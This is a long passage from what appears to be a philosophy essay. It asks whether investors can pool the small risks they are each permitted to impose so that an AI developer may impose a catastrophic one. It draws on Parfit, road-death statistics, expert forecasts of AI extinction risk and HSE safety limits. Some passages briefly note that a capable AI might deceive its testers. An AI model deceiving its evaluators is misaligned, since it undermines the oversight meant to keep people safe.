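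Tenenbaum also accepts what Jackson and Smith find so implausible, that someone can be permitted to do each act in a series but not the whole series. In his example, a man takes his dog to work in a large building, knowing that one colleague is allergic to dogs. She would be harmed only if she and the dog were stuck together in a broken lift, which is very unlikely on any one trip. If it happened, he could apologise and call it a tragic coincidence. But then he gets a job operating the lift, and the dog rides with him all day. Each trip is as safe as before, but he can no longer call an accident a coincidence, because one was likely to happen eventually. Tenenbaum thinks that bringing the dog every day is now wrong, although bringing it very occasionally would still be permissible.

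The dam's owners have a weaker case on this view than on Huemer's. A company whose dam above a town has a 1% chance of bursting each year is endangering the town, and it can't turn that danger into a million trivial risks by issuing a million shares. Under Tenenbaum's sample rules, it would need a very significant good to justify the danger, and perhaps cheap electricity isn't one. A single act that might kill everyone would need at least as much justification, unless the chance was small enough to count as trivial. Tenenbaum thinks the boundary between trivial and serious risk is vague. People who disagree about how likely an AI disaster is could therefore also disagree about whether building the system endangers people or imposes only a trivial risk.

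### Many hands

So far, one person has performed every act in the series. Pooling involves a million people, so its defender can point out that each owner's share of the dam's 100 expected deaths is only one ten-thousandth of a death. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that dividing a total this way is bad moral arithmetic.

Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped underground by rising water. Four people can lift them out by standing on a platform. A fifth could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If all five stand on the platform, each can claim a share of twenty lives. Twenty is more than ten, so if she counts shares, she will join them. But the four would have saved all the miners without her, so the ten other people die needlessly. He concludes that she should consider what difference her act would make.

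An owner's share of the deaths is just as misleading. She adds no deaths if the dam will run whatever she does, and all 100 if she has the deciding vote. A defender could recover the original figure by supposing that each owner has a one in a million chance of casting the deciding vote. An owner's vote for running the dam would then add one ten-thousandth of an expected death, about as much as a year of driving. Parfit does a similar calculation for elections, and he thinks that people shouldn't ignore tiny chances when the stakes are high. If nuclear engineers ignored any component with a one in a million daily chance of causing a catastrophe, a hundred reactors with a thousand such components each would cause a catastrophe about every ten days on average.

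Parfit's best-known example suggests that her vote might still be wrong. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim is in severe pain by the end of the day. The torturers then change the system so that each presses a button once, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims end up in the same pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

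Parfit thinks that each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts just as wrongly as he did under the old system. One possible reason is that a tiny increase in pain for each of a thousand people is a lot of pain altogether. Parfit finds this plausible, but he knows that many people don't. They would excuse a lone torturer who pressed the button once, on a day when his victims were already in pain from natural causes. So Parfit prefers to argue that each torturer acts wrongly because he knows that enough others will press their buttons, and that together they will cause great suffering.

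Parfit starts from what the group does and concludes that each contribution is wrong. A defender of pooling reasons in the opposite direction, from innocent contributions to the conclusion that the group may go ahead. She could try to argue from Parfit's own principle that if a group's wrongdoing always makes its members' contributions wrong, then a group whose members' contributions are innocent must be innocent too. That inference is valid, but to use it she would have to know that voting for the dam is innocent before she knows whether running the dam is. Her permission to drive doesn't establish that voting is innocent, because driving contributes nothing to the dam.

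Frank Jackson, who co-wrote the skier argument, has disagreed with Parfit about whether an act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses this dispute. Suppose an act can't be wrong for that reason, and each torturer does nothing wrong. The thousand torturers still do something terrible together, so this would be another case in which each person may act but all of them together may not.

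### A principle that could fill the gap

The owners may still be permitted to run the dam, since an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. If the bridge could carry twenty tonnes, Ana and Ben could cross it together because it would be strong enough, not because each may cross alone. The defender needs a further premise about when permissions combine.

The best candidate probably joins Huemer's condition to the one that Aboodi and his co-authors suggest:

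> Suppose each of several people may do an act whether or not the others do theirs, and all the acts together expose nobody to more risk than she can be asked to bear. Then they may all do their acts, and an agent may do all of the acts on their behalf.

This handles the earlier examples fairly well. It allows a million careful motorists to drive, and a delivery company to run a million equally careful vans. It doesn't allow Ana and Ben to cross together, because each may cross only if the other doesn't. It doesn't give the pond owners permission either, because together they expose the residents to too much risk.

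It also doesn't apply to the dam, because the owners don't have a million separate acts for the company to do for them. The defender would have to loosen it so that it combined amounts of risk instead of acts. A million people who may each cause one ten-thousandth of an expected death could then cause 100 expected deaths through a single act, as long as no one person's risk was too high.

If the most anyone can be asked to bear is a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, as in Charles Fried's risk pool, the dam fails even the loosened version. It would pass if the owners strengthened the wall until its yearly chance of bursting was 1 in 10,000. The permissions of 10,000 owners would then be enough to cover the one expected death a year.

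The loosened principle strangely lets 10,000 people own this safer dam but forbids one person to own it alone, because one person's allowance covers only one ten-thousandth of an expected death. The woman who lives below the dam faces the same chance of drowning in both cases. If she has a good objection to the single owner, it is hard to see how she could lose it when that owner sells some shares. If she has no good objection, the single owner didn't need 9,999 co-owners to make owning the dam permissible.

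## How much risk pooled permissions could supply, in numbers

If people can combine amounts of risk, we can calculate how much a company would receive from its investors, and so how dangerous an act it could permissibly perform. Suppose that every investor may transfer to the company all the risk she imposes by using the roads, and that the company may use the total for a single act. These assumptions concede nearly everything that the objections so far have denied to the defender of pooling.

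### Adding up the roads

The World Health Organization (WHO) counts road deaths worldwide. Its newest figure, in WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), is 1.16 million for 2025. The world has about 8.2 billion people, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). The calculation has four steps:

1. 1.16 million divided by 8.2 billion is about 0.000141. So the average person accounts for about 1/7,070 of a road death a year, slightly more than a motorist in the running example.
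2. Everybody's road risk together comes to 1.16 million expected deaths a year. A yearly 1 in 7,070 chance of killing everyone alive has the same expected deaths.
3. If 100 million average people invest (a round number, not a count of AI investors), they contribute about 14,100 expected deaths a year. That equals a yearly chance of about 1 in 580,000 of killing everyone.
4. A 1% chance of human extinction is 82 million expected deaths, or about 5,800 times what the 100 million investors can supply in a year.

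To cover a 1% risk in one year, the company would need about 580 billion investors, roughly 70 times the number of people alive. If everyone on Earth invested, they would have to save up their allowances for about 71 years.

Other counts of road deaths are similar. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), a fact sheet published two months before the newest figure, gives 1.19 million a year. The Global Burden of Disease study, a separate research project, put the toll at 1.34 million in 2023, according to the Kenyan newspaper *The Star* (2026).

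| Road deaths a year | Everyone's pool, as a chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths covered by 100 million investors | The same, as a chance of killing everyone | 1% extinction risk compared with the investors' pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 million (WHO, newest) | 1 in 7,070 | 14,100 | 1 in 580,000 | 5,800 times |
| 1.19 million (WHO, fact sheet) | 1 in 6,890 | 14,500 | 1 in 565,000 | 5,650 times |
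| 1.34 million (The Star) | 1 in 6,120 | 16,300 | 1 in 502,000 | 5,020 times |

The population figure matters even less. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a projection of 8.3 billion people for July 2026, reproduced from the United Nations, and using it changes the results by only 1% to 3%.

Most of the assumptions behind these figures favour the defender. The calculation treats every road death as the result of a risk that one person imposed on another, but a driver who hits a tree and dies alone imposed that risk on nobody else. More than half of the dead are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Other people's vehicles presumably killed most of the pedestrians, but a motorcyclist can also crash alone. If only half the deaths count, the investors' pool falls to about 7,100.

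The total also includes people killed by drunk or speeding drivers, who had no permission to impose those risks. And it is calculated as if investors were as dangerous as the average person. According to WHO, 92% of road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries, which have only about 60% of the world's vehicles. Rich countries, where many investors presumably live, therefore have roughly one-eighth as many deaths per vehicle as those countries. The difference per person is smaller, because people in rich countries own more vehicles.

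People also impose ordinary risks off the road, for instance by spreading flu or burning wood. Suppose that all these risks together are ten times as large as the road risk, and that an investor may impose fifty years' worth of her permitted risk at once. The 100 million investors together would still be permitted to impose only about a twelfth of a 1% risk, and they would have to stop driving, lighting fires and going out with a cold.

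### Estimates of the risk from AI

To compare this pool with the risk from AI, we need the probability that AI will cause a stated number of deaths within a stated period. Few published estimates give both the number and the period.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). That is at least 820 million expected deaths, again about 5,800 times what 100 million investors could supply over the same ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50% but gave no date. These are the personal opinions of people who chose to speak publicly about the danger, and other researchers would give much lower figures.

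*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger sample, from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Multiplying these figures by the world's population would not give expected deaths, because people who have permanently lost control of their future may still be alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates four outcomes for this reason: a disaster from which people recover (though it could kill billions), an irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent disempowerment, and extinction.

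*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, is even harder to convert into deaths. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. Between rounds, they saw the panel's ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

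The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% probability of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With cost-effective precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

But "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. If every catastrophe in the 21.5% killed exactly a million people, there would be 215,000 expected deaths, about three times what the permissions of 100 million investors could cover in five years. If every one were an extinction, expected deaths would be about 25,000 times what those permissions could cover. If they were all financial crashes that killed nobody, there would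 be no expected deaths to cover. The study gives no basis for choosing among these cases.

The researchers also say that the 24 figures can't be combined into a probability of at least one catastrophe. They point out that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and who often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

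The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the most usable figures because it defines catastrophe by how many people die. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert forecast was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if it progresses rapidly.

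Ten per cent of humanity is 820 million people, so even a 0.08% chance of killing at least that many means at least 656,000 expected deaths. From the survey to the end of 2030, the pooled permissions of 100 million investors could cover about 64,000 expected deaths, a tenth of what the company would need. Under rapid progress, the company would need about 130 times what they could supply. These figures are minimums, since the catastrophe might kill far more than 10% of people, but they are for the whole industry, not a single company.

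If progress is slow, the permissions of about a billion average investors would come close to covering the minimum risk until 2030. Whether pooling could work therefore depends partly on how fast progress is, and forecasts of that vary enormously.

### One in a million, many times over

A company would need even fewer pooled permissions if its next system had only a one in a million chance of killing everyone. Häggström calculates that this would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one technical product. The permissions of about 57 million average investors could add up to that much risk.

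Häggström gives the 8,000 deaths serious weight but doesn't think the calculation alone settles whether the release is wrong. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm reminds him of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite reward should outweigh everything else. Decision theorists still disagree about whether such reasoning is sound. If it always were, crossing the street could be wrong because of a sufficiently huge imagined disaster.

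A company that wanted to use the pool would also have to know that its risk was this small. Häggström believes that current risks are well into double-digit percentages, and that developers should have to prove otherwise before they release anything. He doesn't think their tests can do that, because testers can't try every situation a system will meet, a capable system might deceive them, and testing exposes them to the system. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of autonomously replicating itself and gathering resources. That may have been a fair summary of the evidence, but "probably" doesn't establish that a risk is as low as 1 in 580,000.

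Risks also accumulate over releases. Häggström notes that if each release has a 2% chance of killing everyone, humanity is more likely extinct than alive after a few dozen. If the chances are independent, it takes 35 releases, since 0.98³⁵ is just under one half. The real chances might fall over time, because surviving each release is some evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared. But a developer can't reuse the whole allowance for every new model. Two releases in a year, each with a one-in-a-million risk, would already exceed what 100 million investors can supply.

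### Arguments from benefits

Some people would accept much larger risks because of what AI might achieve. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI that year, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe that person would accept in return for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

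Many readers took this for his estimate of the danger. In a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it wasn't, then gave an estimate that happened to be about the same. He put the chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and thought it at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had thought the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from causes such as nuclear war or climate change, was far above 2%. He favoured going ahead with "extreme caution".

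A 2% chance of extinction amounts to 164 million expected deaths, over 11,000 times the number that the permissions of 100 million investors could cover in a year. Aaronson's case depends on the knowledge that people would gain and the other disasters that AI might prevent, so it doesn't need those permissions and would be just as strong if OpenAI had one shareholder.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more extreme case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), comparing building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so a 1% chance of extinction means as many expected deaths as 16 months of ordinary mortality. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those ordinary deaths, waiting 16 months for it would lead to as many expected deaths as taking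 the risk.

In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence might bring cures and rejuvenation that raise this to 1,400 years, which is how long people would last on average if they always had a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

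which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expected rapid progress to raise life expectancy by ten years. If we treat that as ten extra years for everyone alive, the limit is 20%. Company leaders promise larger gains. OpenAI's president, for example, has suggested that AI could make death a choice (TechSpot, *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice*, 2026).

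The simple model also compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay and assumes that safety research makes launching safer over time, waiting is often better for the people alive today. In most of his cases the best delay is short, usually less than ten years, but someone who could halve the risk by waiting a year or two would find it hard to justify not waiting.

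In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He also thinks the model misrepresents what people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom could reply that people who decline the gamble give up centuries of life through a failure of imagination. Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism, and it is hard to see why the developer's idea of a good bargain should bind people who have refused it.

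### What expected deaths hide

So far we have compared risks only by their averages. In the dam example, the motorists and the dam each kill 100 people a year on average, but the dam's death toll varies far more from year to year.

The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If each motorist kills at most one person, she adds 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 0.0001, to the variance. The variances of independent risks add up, so a million motorists have a variance of about 100 and a standard deviation of about 10. The dam kills either 10,000 people or nobody, so its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 10,000², or 990,000, and its standard deviation is about 995.

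The total toll from independent risks becomes more predictable, relative to its size, as their number grows. With four million motorists, the average toll rises to 400, but the standard deviation only doubles, to 20. If instead the town below the dam has four times as many residents, the average also rises to 400, but the standard deviation rises to nearly 4,000, because the same flood would drown the new residents and the old ones.

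Real road deaths aren't fully independent, since an ice storm or a new speed limit affects many drivers at once, but they are regular enough for people to learn from them. WHO reports that ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021, and that laws on speed and drink-driving are known to work. Safety officials can find out what works because crashes happen constantly and leave witnesses.

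The dam's owners get hardly any such information. If its yearly chance of bursting is 1%, it has about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, that rises to 95%. After fifty years without a burst, the owners would still have little idea which figure was right. The problem is worse for an extinction risk, because nobody would be left to correct the estimate afterwards. For road deaths, a figure of "100 expected deaths" is close to a count, but for the dam it depends on an engineer's judgement, and for AI it depends on opinions that differ by a factor of hundreds.

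This is a problem for another of Aaronson's arguments. He observed in 2023 that ChatGPT's death toll apparently stood at zero, and asked whether curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until AI did at least 0.001% of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. For cars alone, 0.001% is about 12 deaths a year. This is a reasonable test for products that hurt people one at a time, but the dam also passes it in 99 years out of 100 and would have no deaths on record until the flood.

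Correlation also makes a risk harder to insure. An insurer can collect premiums in advance to compensate the motorists' victims because the number of victims barely changes from year to year, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

### Whether concentrated deaths are worse

Some safety regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once, but there is a good case against giving concentrated deaths extra weight. A woman who drowns with 9,999 neighbours loses no more than a woman who dies alone in a crash. Suppose a government could prevent either 100 scattered deaths or 80 concentrated ones for the same money. If it chose the 80 because it gave concentrated deaths extra weight, 20 more people would die on average.

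Suppose a million people must live with one of two dangers. Either motorists give each of them a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, or a dam has a 1 in 11,000 chance of failing and killing them all. Each person is safer with the dam. A planner who chose the motorists to avoid a disaster would be raising each person's chance of death, supposedly for her own good. Some people might prefer the dam even if the expected deaths were equal, since the motorists would cause about 100 deaths every year and the dam would usually cause none.

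Neutrality is also the assumption most favourable to pooling. If concentrated deaths count for more, 14,100 scattered deaths can't offset 14,100 expected deaths in one catastrophe, and the company would need even more investors. Bostrom's argument depends on a similar assumption, because he weighs the chance of everyone dying together against the certainty that they will otherwise die one by one.

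The usual reply is that people care about more than their own survival. Someone may hope that her children will outlive her and that people will go on speaking her language. She can reasonably prefer the separate 1 in 10,000 risk, although it is slightly more dangerous to her, because it almost certainly spares nearly everyone else. A defender of neutrality can accept this and count the loss of the community as a further harm. Every death would still count equally, but expected deaths alone would no longer be enough to compare a dam with a road.

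Counting future generations makes a larger difference. Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants. Häggström shows the effect on the arithmetic using Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If we count each of them as a death, a one in a million chance of extinction means 10 billion expected deaths instead of 8,000. Covering that would take about 700,000 times what the permissions of 100 million investors supply in a year.

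Bostrom has also estimated that so many people could live in the future that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would mean trillions of expected deaths, though philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist can lose anything. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people but now considers it an impractical detour when arguing about AI, and he would rather discuss the people who might be killed by 2030.

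## Experiments, surveys and safety rules on shared risk and mass disaster

Most of the judgments about the dam so far have come from philosophers and lawyers, and other people might not share them. Psychologists have asked laypeople about accidents and dangerous technologies for decades, and regulators have had to set limits on how often factory accidents may kill people living nearby. These findings and rules can't settle what is permissible, because a whole society can accept something wrong. But defenders of pooling start from the fact that nearly everybody accepts careful driving, so they can hardly ignore what people think about other risks.

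### Two bicycles and a chemical spill

Sanders, Kugler and colleagues ran four studies on when laypeople would make someone pay for an accident he could not have prevented (*Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, Wake Forest Law Review, 2014). They tried to write one story without any of the usual reasons for liability. A Mr Blair, riding his bicycle on his own time, hits a small spike hidden under leaves. His tyre blows out and he runs into another cyclist, who recovers fully but has a hospital bill of about $15,000. Even the best riders would have lost control. The risk is normal, and it is reciprocal because the other cyclist endangered Blair just as much.

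In the last study, 235 people recruited online each read one of four stories. Among those who read the bicycle story and received no legal instruction, 54% imposed no liability, about a third made Blair pay part of the bill, and 11% made him pay all of it (a footnote gives 13%). On average they awarded the injured man about a quarter of his costs. Other participants imagined themselves as jurors and learned that American courts impose liability in such cases only for negligence. Only 7% of them made Blair pay anything, and none made him pay in full.

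In the chemical story, a valve fails on a tank car in a rail yard, and 5,000 gallons of a toxic chemical spill out. The valve had passed an inspection that day, and nobody working for the railway could have detected the defect inside it. The police evacuate the nearby homes, but a man using power tools in his cellar doesn't hear them knock. He breathes the fumes and recovers fully, but has a $15,000 bill.

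| Accident | Imposed some liability, no legal instruction | Imposed some liability, told the negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hits bicycle | 46% | 7% |
| Private truck hits bicycle | 58% | 13% |
| Company truck hits bicycle | 43% | 17% |
| Chemical spill | 83% | 44% |

This fits Fletcher's view that reciprocal risk brings no liability, but the spill differs from the bicycle accident in other ways too. The defendant is a company, and the chemical is frightening. Also, 41% of readers rated the railway as less than purely innocent, compared with 7% for Blair on his bicycle. Among people who thought the defendant entirely innocent and had no legal instruction, 62% imposed some liability for the spill and 44% for the bicycle accident, a much smaller gap.

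The truck makes a better test, because Blair hits the same spike and only his vehicle changes. In an earlier study of 256 people, 63% imposed some liability when he was driving a truck and 42% when he was cycling. In the last study, responses to the truck and bicycle stories did not differ significantly. So reciprocity probably matters to people, but less than Fletcher's theory suggests. A large minority would make even the innocent cyclist pay something.

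Sanders and colleagues also varied whether Blair was working for his company at the time. In a study of 198 people, 58% imposed some liability if he was on business and 46% if he wasn't. When they repeated the study, the effect was weaker but in the same direction. These results don't suggest that people think a company may do more than a private person.

This is still only indirect evidence about pooling, because Sanders and colleagues asked who should pay, not whether Blair was permitted to ride, and they didn't vary the number of people behind the company. A direct test would be to describe the same dam to everyone, with one owner for half the participants and a million for the other half, and ask whether the company may run it.

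Watching what people do isn't necessarily better than asking them, because careful behaviour alone doesn't reveal its motive. Eisenberg and Engel (2016), in *Unpacking Negligence Liability*, ran a laboratory experiment on a situation much like the dam's, in which one person profits from an activity that is risky for an outsider and could reduce the risk at some cost. As a review in the law journal Jotwell explains, such a person may take care because the law would make her pay, or because she already thinks it wrong to harm a bystander. The experiment tried to separate these motives.

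### How much risk people say they accept

Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) made the best-known early estimate of acceptable risk, basing it on behaviour. Starr assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance of benefits and risks by trial and error, so we can infer this balance from accident statistics. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he concluded that the public will accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards with the same benefits, such as food preservatives.

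Taken literally, this would count strongly against the dam. If driving counts as voluntary and people accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death from it, they would accept only 1 in 10 million from an equally beneficial involuntary hazard, and the dam is 100,000 times as dangerous as that. But Starr's assumption is doubtful, because people may live with a danger they don't know about or can't stop. Trial and error also can't find the acceptable level of a risk if one disaster would prevent any further trials.

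In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and three co-authors asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants judged how risky or beneficial each one was, and how much safer it would have to be, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. They also rated each risk on nine features, such as whether people take it voluntarily and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once.

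Two broad factors accounted for most of the variation in these features. *Dread* was highest for risks that seemed catastrophic and certain to be fatal, and *unknown risk* was highest for risks that seemed new and poorly understood. Voluntariness, which Starr had thought decisive, was one of several influences, along with familiarity, control and the potential for catastrophe. The participants were also willing to accept somewhat more risk from things they considered more beneficial.

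Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with the same 30 items and 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the risks had hardly changed in 35 years. But people no longer accepted more risk from more beneficial activities, and although they considered dreaded activities riskier, dread didn't significantly predict how much risk they would accept. Neither sample was large enough for a precise comparison, but the replication gives little support to the common claim that the public accepts far less risk when it might be catastrophic.

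One of the new results raises a problem for the pooling argument's first premise. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants thought motor vehicles should be about five to eight times safer than they are, depending on whether participants judged risks or benefits first. They wanted nuclear power to be only about two and a half times safer. If a motorist's permission covers only the road risk that people find acceptable, the million motorists can pool permission for between 13 and 21 expected deaths a year, not 100.

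These answers may be a poor measure of what is morally permissible, though. The same participants rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items but thought the current level of risk from handguns was about right. Perhaps they doubted that anything could be done about them, or valued the freedom to own them.

The list of 30 items didn't include AI. Someone who rated a frontier AI system on the same nine features would probably put it near nuclear power, since the people it endangers haven't chosen the risk, can't control it, and might all die at once. But nuclear power, which was one of the most extreme items on both factors in 1978, had dropped to tenth on unknown risk by 2013. People's fear of AI might also fade as the technology becomes familiar, whether or not it becomes safer.

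A poll in which most people rejected the risks of advanced AI would be evidence that the people at risk had not consented, though it wouldn't prove that imposing those risks is wrong. For Cohen or Häggström, the lack of consent would count against the developers even if the respondents had poor reasons for refusing.

### A regulator's limits

Pilon sorted risks into three bands but didn't say where the boundaries were. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, has a similar scheme with numerical limits. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A risk above 1 in 10,000 to a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 to a worker, is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, as long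 as whoever creates it keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable.

HSE treats the figures as guidelines and notes that the upper limits "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. For example, in the late 1990s the public's yearly risk of death from using gas was about 1 in 1.5 million. The motorists in the running example are at the public limit of 1 in 10,000, while the dam's risk is a hundred times that limit. HSE puts the risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so living below the dam would roughly double a person's yearly risk.

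The upper limit comes from what HSE calls an *equity-based* criterion, which starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE combines this with cost-benefit analysis, because that analysis alone sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person.

An activity can meet limits on individual risk and still risk killing many people at once. According to *Societal risk criteria*, by the consultancy TÜV Rheinland, a rare disaster may pose very little risk to each person and still seem unacceptable when many people are exposed. HSE therefore also uses *FN-curves*, which show, for every number N, how often accidents kill N or more people.

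Suppose that each fatal crash in the running example kills one person. The motorists' curve then starts at 100 accidents a year and falls to zero once N is more than 1. The dam's curve starts much lower, at one accident per hundred years, but stays at that level up to N = 10,000. Adding up a curve's heights at every N gives the expected deaths a year, which are 100 × 1 for the motorists and 0.01 × 10,000 for the dam. Both totals are 100, even though the curves have very different shapes.

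HSE's limit for mass accidents is a single point on such a graph. HSE considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The dam causes an accident of that size every hundred years on average, 50 times as often as the limit allows, while the motorists never cause one.

To find a limit for accidents that kill 10,000 people, we have to extend HSE's rule. On a neutral rule, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times rarer, so that the expected deaths stay the same. On the stricter Dutch rule, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times rarer. Starting both from HSE's limit makes the difference easy to see:

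| Deaths in one accident | Neutral rule | Dutch rule, from the same starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 200 million a year |

A flood that kills 10,000 people is 200 times as deadly as an accident that kills 50. It must be 200 times rarer under the neutral rule and 40,000 (200²) times rarer under the Dutch rule. The dam is 10,000 times too dangerous under the neutral rule and 2 million times under the Dutch rule.

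The dam with the strengthened wall, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting each year, just meets HSE's limit for individual risk and also meets the limit for accidents that kill 50 or more. But for a town of 10,000, it is still 100 times too dangerous under the neutral rule and 20,000 times too dangerous under the Dutch rule.

The dam's owners would fail even if regulators had no special aversion to mass death. The neutral rule gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together, but the owners still fail it because HSE's starting point allows very little risk from one site, about one expected death per century from accidents of this kind.

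HSE also applies the limit to the site as a whole. It counts all the chemical plants and stores that one company controls at one location as a single activity, so the company can't raise its limit by dividing the site into smaller units. Issuing more shares doesn't raise the limit either. If HSE's rule followed the pooling argument, a plant's neighbours would have to accept more danger each time the company found new investors.

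A company with ten sites has ten limits, so the total risk it may impose does grow, as a defender might point out. But the ten sites, like the delivery company's vans, will usually have separate accidents.

These numbers have less authority than their precision suggests. HSE based the limit for mass accidents on ministers' judgment that the risk from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was "just tolerable" after improvements, so the limit reflects a political judgment about one place. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as flooding from a burst dam. Applying it to human extinction would be even harder to justify.

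HSE also hasn't enforced the limit very strictly. It estimates that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites had a greater than 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that could harm 50 or more people. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers such sites, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction when the only concern is the number of people who might die together. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that a decision about whether a safety measure costs too much should reflect the chance of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A company may therefore have to spend more on safety because of a possible mass accident, even if nobody forces it to meet the limit.

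### Whether fear of disaster is a bias

Critics think that the public and its officials worry about the wrong things. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) asks whether officials overreact to rare but vivid dangers, such as nuclear accidents and chemical releases, and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. She notes that most people who die early don't die in a collective disaster.

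People are also bad at thinking about very small probabilities. According to *Risk Within Reason*, they have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million, although the first is 100 times as large. Few people are therefore likely to have a reliable intuition about whether the chance of a flood should be 1 in a million or 1 in 200 million.

This is a good reason to distrust strong feelings about tiny risks, but it doesn't show that people fear disasters too much. Someone who can't tell the two probabilities apart might just as easily worry too little about the larger one. The objection also doesn't apply to the dam as it stands, since a yearly risk of 1 in 100 isn't tiny.

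Slovic and colleagues found that laypeople's estimates of yearly deaths are somewhat like experts' estimates. But when the same people judge "risk", they also consider things like the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. At least part of their disagreement with experts is therefore about what matters, and better statistics wouldn't remove that part.

They also think people treat some accidents as warnings. In one small study, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents that differed in how many people died and how much they revealed about the danger. A bus that skids on ice reveals little, because everybody knows ice is slippery. But if a car crashes because its new steering system is badly designed, every car of that model may be dangerous.

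The women thought that accidents with more deaths caused more grief. But the number of deaths did not affect how worried they would be or how much effort they thought should go into preventing another accident. Those judgments depended on how much the accident revealed about the risk. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor fits this pattern. It caused no immediate deaths, but it transformed the nuclear industry because people took it as a sign that nobody understood reactors well enough.

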